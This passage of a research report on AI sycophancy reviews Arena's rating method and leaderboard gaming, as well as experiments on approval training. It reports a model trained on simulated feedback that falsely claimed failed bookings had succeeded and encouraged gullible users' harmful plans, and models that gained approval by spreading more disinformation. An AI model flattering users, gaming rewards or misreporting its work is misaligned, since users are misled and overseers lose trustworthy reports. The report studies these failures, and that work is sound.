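In an experiment, 200 participants rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, and thought the person in the wrong would be more likely to listen to them. The result held among participants who agreed that the person was in the wrong. Model-written answers were already more receptive, and their ratings improved by only 0.13 points. These ratings show that people like tactful criticism, but not that they act on it. Similar evidence about which answers people like may have led developers to reward flattery.

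Isley and colleagues therefore measured deference separately. They gave models the same conflict once in the user's own words and once as a neutral third-person account, and checked whether the user's version got a milder verdict. A score of 0.5 means the change in wording made no difference. Three leading models scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Telling two of them to be more receptive raised their scores to 0.54 and 0.56, so the instruction also produced some deference. When the models reached a verdict first and made the wording more receptive afterwards, the scores stayed at 0.50 and 0.48.

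The objection applies only partly to the Meta audit, whose grader doesn't treat supportive language as a fault unless it endorses a claim that needed correction. However, its scale rates a soft challenge as more agreeable than a strong one, so some of the 10.6% and 8.6% margins may reflect a preference for tact. The much smaller figures for inappropriate agreement are less open to this objection.

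*Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways of measuring sycophancy, including giving the model a description of the user and asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer. None of the studies it reviews measured how people perceive the behaviour, although flattery is by definition meant to please someone. A model that abandons a correct answer when questioned may be unreliable rather than sycophantic. The paper suggests calling such results "agreeableness bias" unless researchers have asked people how they perceive the model's behaviour.

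The Meta team had researchers and experts check its grader by judging whether agreement was appropriate, but it did not ask users whether they felt flattered. Users' perceptions would help distinguish flattery from error, but they can't settle whether an answer is harmful, since someone who doesn't notice flattery may be the person it misleads most.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is the closest thing language models have to a shared benchmark built on users' reactions. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them, then vote for the better one or declare a tie. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the votes into a rating for each model. Reward models are fitted with the same formula, but they score individual answers rather than whole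 models.

On the usual scale for such ratings, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. The formula takes account of opponents, so a model that wins half its votes against strong rivals gets a higher rating than one that wins half against weak ones.

Small rating differences mean very little to a user. In the first week of September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the *AI大模型周榜* (2026) ("Weekly ranking of large AI models") from the Chinese technology site IT之家 with 1507 points, give or take 5. The top ten all scored at least 1492. By the rating formula, a voter would choose the leader over the tenth model about 52% of the time.

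A 2024 paper by the project's founders found good agreement between community votes and expert ratings, according to AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*. But voters also respond to presentation. In 2024 the operators adjusted the rating formula for the length of answers and their use of headings, bold type and lists. Length had by far the strongest influence. After the change, small models such as GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Longer answers may also be more complete, so voters weren't necessarily wrong to prefer them.

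*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the leaderboard. GPT-4o succeeded there despite little progress on OpenAI's internal tests, which is consistent with this warning.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million Arena votes and 243 models. It found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. In the first three months of 2025, Google tested ten private versions, and Meta tested 27 just before it released Llama 4. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies on the leaderboard, though others came from universities.

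Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. The researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. That is a small advantage in quality, but it is more than the gap between first and tenth place in September 2026.

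Testing different versions gives a company a further advantage, because it can find the one that Arena's voters prefer. Two variants of another Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097. The paper estimates the total advantage at about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another, so neither estimate is reliable.

Private tests also give companies data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights received under 30% combined. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test drawn from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The same data helped little on other tasks, which makes this an example of Goodhart's law on a benchmark of human preferences.

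Arena's operators rejected much of the criticism. They replied that any company could submit models for testing, that the simulations were flawed, and that the leaderboard lists only models that companies have released. New votes after a release would gradually remove the part of an inflated score that came from luck, but not the advantage of having picked the version Arena's voters liked best.

In April 2025, Meta advertised its Llama 4 Maverick model with the Arena score of an experimental version that was tuned for conversation and not released. Arena's operators said that Meta's interpretation of their policy did not match what they expected, published a sample of the votes and changed the policy. Many of the winning answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. The released version later ranked far lower. Meta said that it experiments with all kinds of custom variants, and denied having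 trained its models on test sets.

The episode is good evidence that a company can adapt a model to please voters. It is harder to say whether those voters were misled, because some people do want a chattier model. However, Meta's customers could not download the model that had won.

### Arena as a business

Arena kept growing despite the disputes, and it reports more than ten million monthly users and 82 million votes. According to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026, up from $1.7 billion in January. Arena makes its money by selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). It calls itself a neutral third party, but it ranks some of its own customers.

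Arena's history complicates the rival explanation that commercial incentives led to engagement targets. University researchers made users' preferences the score before they had anything to sell. This was sensible, since multiple-choice tests are a poor measure of open-ended conversation. Companies then had a commercial reason to pursue a high score, because a high rank attracts attention. The benchmark and the incentive reinforced each other, and their effects can't be separated using the evidence from Arena.

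In *$100M in eight months*, Arena tells its users that their votes are "guiding AI towards your values". Votes between two answers are weak evidence of people's values, for the same reason that clicks are, though voters at least read both options first. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) ("Nearly doubled in just ten months") describes Arena's new alignment ranking, which tests whether models take actions nobody requested, attribute facts to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. A voter comparing two confident answers could easily miss all three faults. The same article reports that businesses now want to know which model suits their own needs, so Arena also has a commercial reason to measure more than votes.

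## Controlled experiments on approval-trained models and their users

To find out how a reward changes a model, researchers have to train the model on it and compare the result with the original. Meta's researchers did this with written rubrics. Others have used simulated users, language models instructed to react as a person might. Such experiments can isolate the effect of a reward, which OpenAI's post-mortem could not, but they provide little evidence of how the answers affect real people. Researchers have studied that by randomly assigning volunteers to agreeable and disagreeable chatbots.

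### Training on simulated thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, who rated its answers. The researchers then trained it to write more answers like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. The method uses ratings of individual answers, so it suits thumbs-up data better than methods that need pairs of answers.

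The conversations came from four settings:

- a user tells a chatbot therapist that they want to do something harmful, such as taking drugs
- a user asks for a booking, and the booking tool fails without the user seeing it
- a user asks whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking
- a user asks a political question that reveals their opinion.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking task, simulated users gave bad ratings when the chatbot admitted an error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to question whether the user should make the trip.

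At first, every simulated user rewarded this kind of answer, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, some gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the rest independent. Even when only 2% were gullible, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice.

An invented example shows why training would find such a small group. Suppose ordinary users give a thumbs-up to 60% of sensible answers and 20% of reckless ones, and gullible users do the reverse. If 2% of users are gullible, giving everyone sensible answers earns a thumbs-up 59.2% of the time, and giving everyone reckless answers earns one 20.8% of the time. Giving reckless answers only to gullible users and sensible answers to the rest earns one 60% of the time, which a company watching its average rating would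 see as a slight improvement.

Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way than users, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, while a user's messages can reveal a lot about them.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and they showed none for the therapy model with 2% gullible users. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in therapy. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about its success and instead discouraged people from booking.

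The experiment shows what training does if some users reward harmful answers, but it can't show how many real users do. The simulated users' backgrounds probably gave clearer clues about their character than most real messages would. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed the same problems, though even those models are small by commercial standards. A company would normally combine users' ratings with other rewards, as Meta did with hearts.

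Two of the researchers, Carroll and Dragan, had earlier simulated recommenders that change people's tastes. With Williams, they later noted that recommender systems already learn from live feedback and simulated users, and they expected similar commercial forces to shape language models. This is a documented link between the two fields, but it consists of a warning about training on user feedback and isn't evidence that the practice came from recommenders.

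### Competing for a simulated audience

A model can also lose accuracy when its audience wants nothing harmful. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, each of whom compared two texts and chose one. In one version of the training, the models learned from the texts most of the audience preferred, and in another they also learned to predict the audience's comments.

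The table shows results for the second version. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original minus 50 percentage points. GPT-4o judged whether each text was misleading or harmful.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Bad behaviour, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | Misrepresentation 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | Misrepresentation 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | Disinformation 5.70% → 7.23%; populism 26.69% → 29.87% |
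| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | Disinformation 5.08% → 6.41%; populism 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | Disinformation 1.66% → 4.79%; encouraging unsafe acts 1.60% → 1.86% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | Disinformation 7.78% → 5.53%; encouraging unsafe acts 0.98% → 1.37% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention.

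Most of the increases are small. Each test used 1,024 products, candidates or news articles, so the rise for Qwen's sales pitches amounts to about four more misleading pitches, with almost no gain in approval. The clearest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the number containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49. On the same task, Llama won approval more often while producing less disinformation, so a gain in approval doesn't always require more disinformation.

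The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of the Llama model. The version with the 6.3-point gain in sales had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation.

The results also depended on who was in the audience. When El and Zou described audience members by age, income and similar facts, misrepresentation still rose by an average of 18% and populism by 19%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

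In 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), human participants said the trained Llama model's sales pitch would make them more likely to buy the product. The simulated audience preferred the trained model's pitches at nearly the same rate, 55.9%. But participants never received the product, so they had no chance to regret buying it. El and Zou acknowledge that training on real users' feedback might do less damage, because people can use outside knowledge to penalize invented claims.

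El and Zou also tried to train an OpenAI model through the company's public service. OpenAI blocked the election task, but the researchers found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

### Training models to be warm

Meta's heart experiment made a chatbot more cheerful and less helpful, but it didn't show whether the tone itself caused errors. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested this more directly in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They took 3,667 messages and answers from real conversations and rewrote the answers in a warmer style without changing their content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the new answers.

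On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often than the originals. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. The gap grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", and was 11.9 points when users expressed sadness. The paper's opening summary gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the overall average.

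The researchers ruled out several other explanations. They trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The error rates of these models ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals', so training in general was not the cause. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test. A company that ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without any training, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

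Ibrahim and colleagues didn't reward these models for approval, so their experiment covers only one step in the argument. If users' reactions favour warmth, and a company trains a model to imitate warm responses as they did, errors may rise even though no user wanted a wrong answer. A company could reduce that risk by rewarding accuracy at the same time, which the experiment didn't test.

### When optimization enlarges a small bias

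Williams and colleagues simulated users who rewarded bad answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when a reward learned from people's choices also favors bad answers.

Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user, and let k be the optimization pressure, which is 1/β in the earlier formula for RLHF. Let A be the average of e^(kr) across the agreeing answers, where r is an answer's reward, and let C be the same average across the answers that correct the user. After ideal training, the share of answers that agree is

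pA / [pA + (1 − p)C].

Agreement becomes more common if A is greater than C, and less common if A is smaller. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that any behaviour becomes more common if it covaries positively with e^(kr) among the starting model's answers.

For example, suppose the starting model agrees 20% of the time, and agreeing answers all score either 0.2 higher or 0.2 lower than corrections:

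| Pressure, k | Agreement if it scores 0.2 higher | Agreement if it scores 0.2 lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 40% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 3% |
| 20 | 93% | 0.5% |

The same training can therefore cause sycophancy or nearly eliminate it, depending on whether the reward favors or penalizes agreement. The result also depends on the starting model. If that model agreed only once in 100,000 answers, it would still agree less than once in 1,000 under a pressure of 20.

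Whether agreement rises or falls under weak pressure depends on which kind of answer has the higher average reward, but under strong pressure a few extreme scores can decide it. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% score 3. Corrections have a much higher average, and at k = 1 agreement falls from 20% to 10%. At k = 3 it rises to 51%, because stronger training heavily favors the rare agreeing answers that score 3. A developer who tested only weak pressure would wrongly conclude that the reward was safe.

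Whether a reward model leans towards agreement or correction depends on comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If the model fits people's choices perfectly, its lean is set by the average log-odds that agreement wins, which can differ from the majority vote. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time in nine such pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth. Agreement wins 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so the model gives correction the higher reward on average. For the same reason, the preference for agreeable answers in Chatbot Arena doesn't by itself show which way a reward model trained on those votes would lean.

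Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%.

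The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and, without retraining the model, kept the answer with the highest reward. As the number of answers increased, agreement became more common on prompts where agreeing answers tended to get higher rewards and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. They also found that a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than the same model without it, but this comparison doesn't show that higher rewards for agreement caused the difference.

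Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The penalty is ln(A/C)/k if A is greater than C, and zero otherwise. In the first example it is 0.2, which cancels the bias and keeps agreement at 20%. They prove that this is the smallest change to the trained model that prevents any increase in agreement. The correction doesn't remove the sycophancy the model started with.

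Shapira and colleagues did not test this correction, although they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The software would have to detect both that the user's belief is false and that the answer endorses it, and training could exploit its mistakes just as it exploits a reward model's.

They also suspect that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, since people may prefer answers that match their own mistakes. Thumbs-up ratings and Arena votes both have the prompt writer as judge. Researchers could test the conjecture cheaply by having other people judge the same answers.

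### How agreeable advice affects people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how flattering advice affects the people who receive it. They first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum that Isley and colleagues also used. The consensus on the forum was that all these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

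Three experiments with 2,405 Americans followed. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of the conflicts from the forum and read an answer that either supported or criticized them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows by how many points the agreeable answers changed participants' ratings on a seven-point scale.

| | First imagined conflict | Second imagined conflict | Own conflict, live chat |
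|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People thus preferred the answers that made them less willing to apologize or make amends. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those given agreeable advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those given critical advice.

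Making the text sound friendlier didn't change its effect on people's judgement. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models for warmth did harm, but the training also changed what the models said, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that users should worry more about what a chatbot endorses than about its tone. Telling people that a human had written the answer made them rate it more highly, but didn't significantly change the effect of agreement.

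The experiments had no neutral adviser, which limits what they show about flattery. For the live chat, according to the paper's earlier version (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism lowering people's confidence, and participants may have disliked a chatbot that condemned them more than they liked one that flattered them.

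The researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts in the live conversations, so some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem because the forum had already judged them, but participants had no personal stake in them. All the ratings came right after one conversation, and nobody checked whether people later apologized or went back to the chatbot.

### Agreeable, challenging and neutral chatbots

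Hall and Hart (2026) added a default chatbot to the comparison. According to Prism Agenda's *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026) ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), 438 participants each discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots: one that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model without special instructions. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who used the challenging chatbot said they had learned more, and they wrote longer, more developed replies.

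The default chatbot had about the same effects as the validating one, so people may already get nearly that much agreement from ordinary chatbots. However, the experiment can't show whether approval training made the default model so agreeable. Participants also reported their own learning, and people may write more when challenged simply because they have to defend themselves.

Two other experiments suggest that people don't always prefer agreement to neutrality. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants gave a balanced chatbot an average trust score of 5.49, a reinforcing one 5.17 and an opposing one 4.56. The gap between the balanced and reinforcing chatbots was small, but the opposing one scored significantly lower than either, which supports the idea that people dislike opposition.

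*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gave 500 people a short conversation with each of three chatbots and asked which one they most wanted to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. Judging by the published test statistic, the remaining 45.4% split about evenly between the neutral and challenging chatbots. Participants therefore tended to prefer flattery even when they had a neutral option.

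### Approval and benefit

The Twitter audit found a gap between what people engaged with and what they said they wanted. With chatbots, the gap is elsewhere, because people say outright that they prefer the agreeable one. A survey of answer quality, the kind of remedy platforms have used against clickbait, would have favoured the sycophantic adviser in all three experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

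More specific questions gave different results. Hall and Hart's participants liked the validating chatbot more but reported learning more from the challenging one. In the three-way choice, people who picked the sycophantic chatbot tended to say it understood them best, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Companies could therefore learn more by asking users what a conversation achieved than whether they liked it.

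These experiments are good evidence that approval can rise while some possible benefits fall. They are weaker evidence that users would reject agreeable chatbots if they understood the effects, because the researchers chose which outcomes to count as benefits. A person might reasonably want comfort after an argument and look for criticism later. The feed audits are stronger on this point because they compared the posts with users' own stated wishes.

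The effects may also build up over time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports that people who used sycophantic AI came to find conversations with other humans harder and less rewarding. This comes closer to measuring lasting harm than a rating given after one chat does, though it still relies on self-reports.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a four-week trial in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes every day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. On average, over 40% of the conversations in the personal group involved emotional support. Among other things, the researchers measured whether people would choose to talk to an AI, a human or both about personal issues. The paper concludes that support from AI is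 better only when people choose it, but that it changes their preferences even when they don't choose it.

A changed preference isn't necessarily harmful, since someone with nobody to confide in may benefit from talking to a chatbot. The trial also used ordinary ChatGPT, so it can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of being listened to. But it raises a problem for companies that treat return visits as proof of value. If daily conversations change whom people want to confide in, some later visits result from earlier ones, and counting them can't show whether the user is better off.
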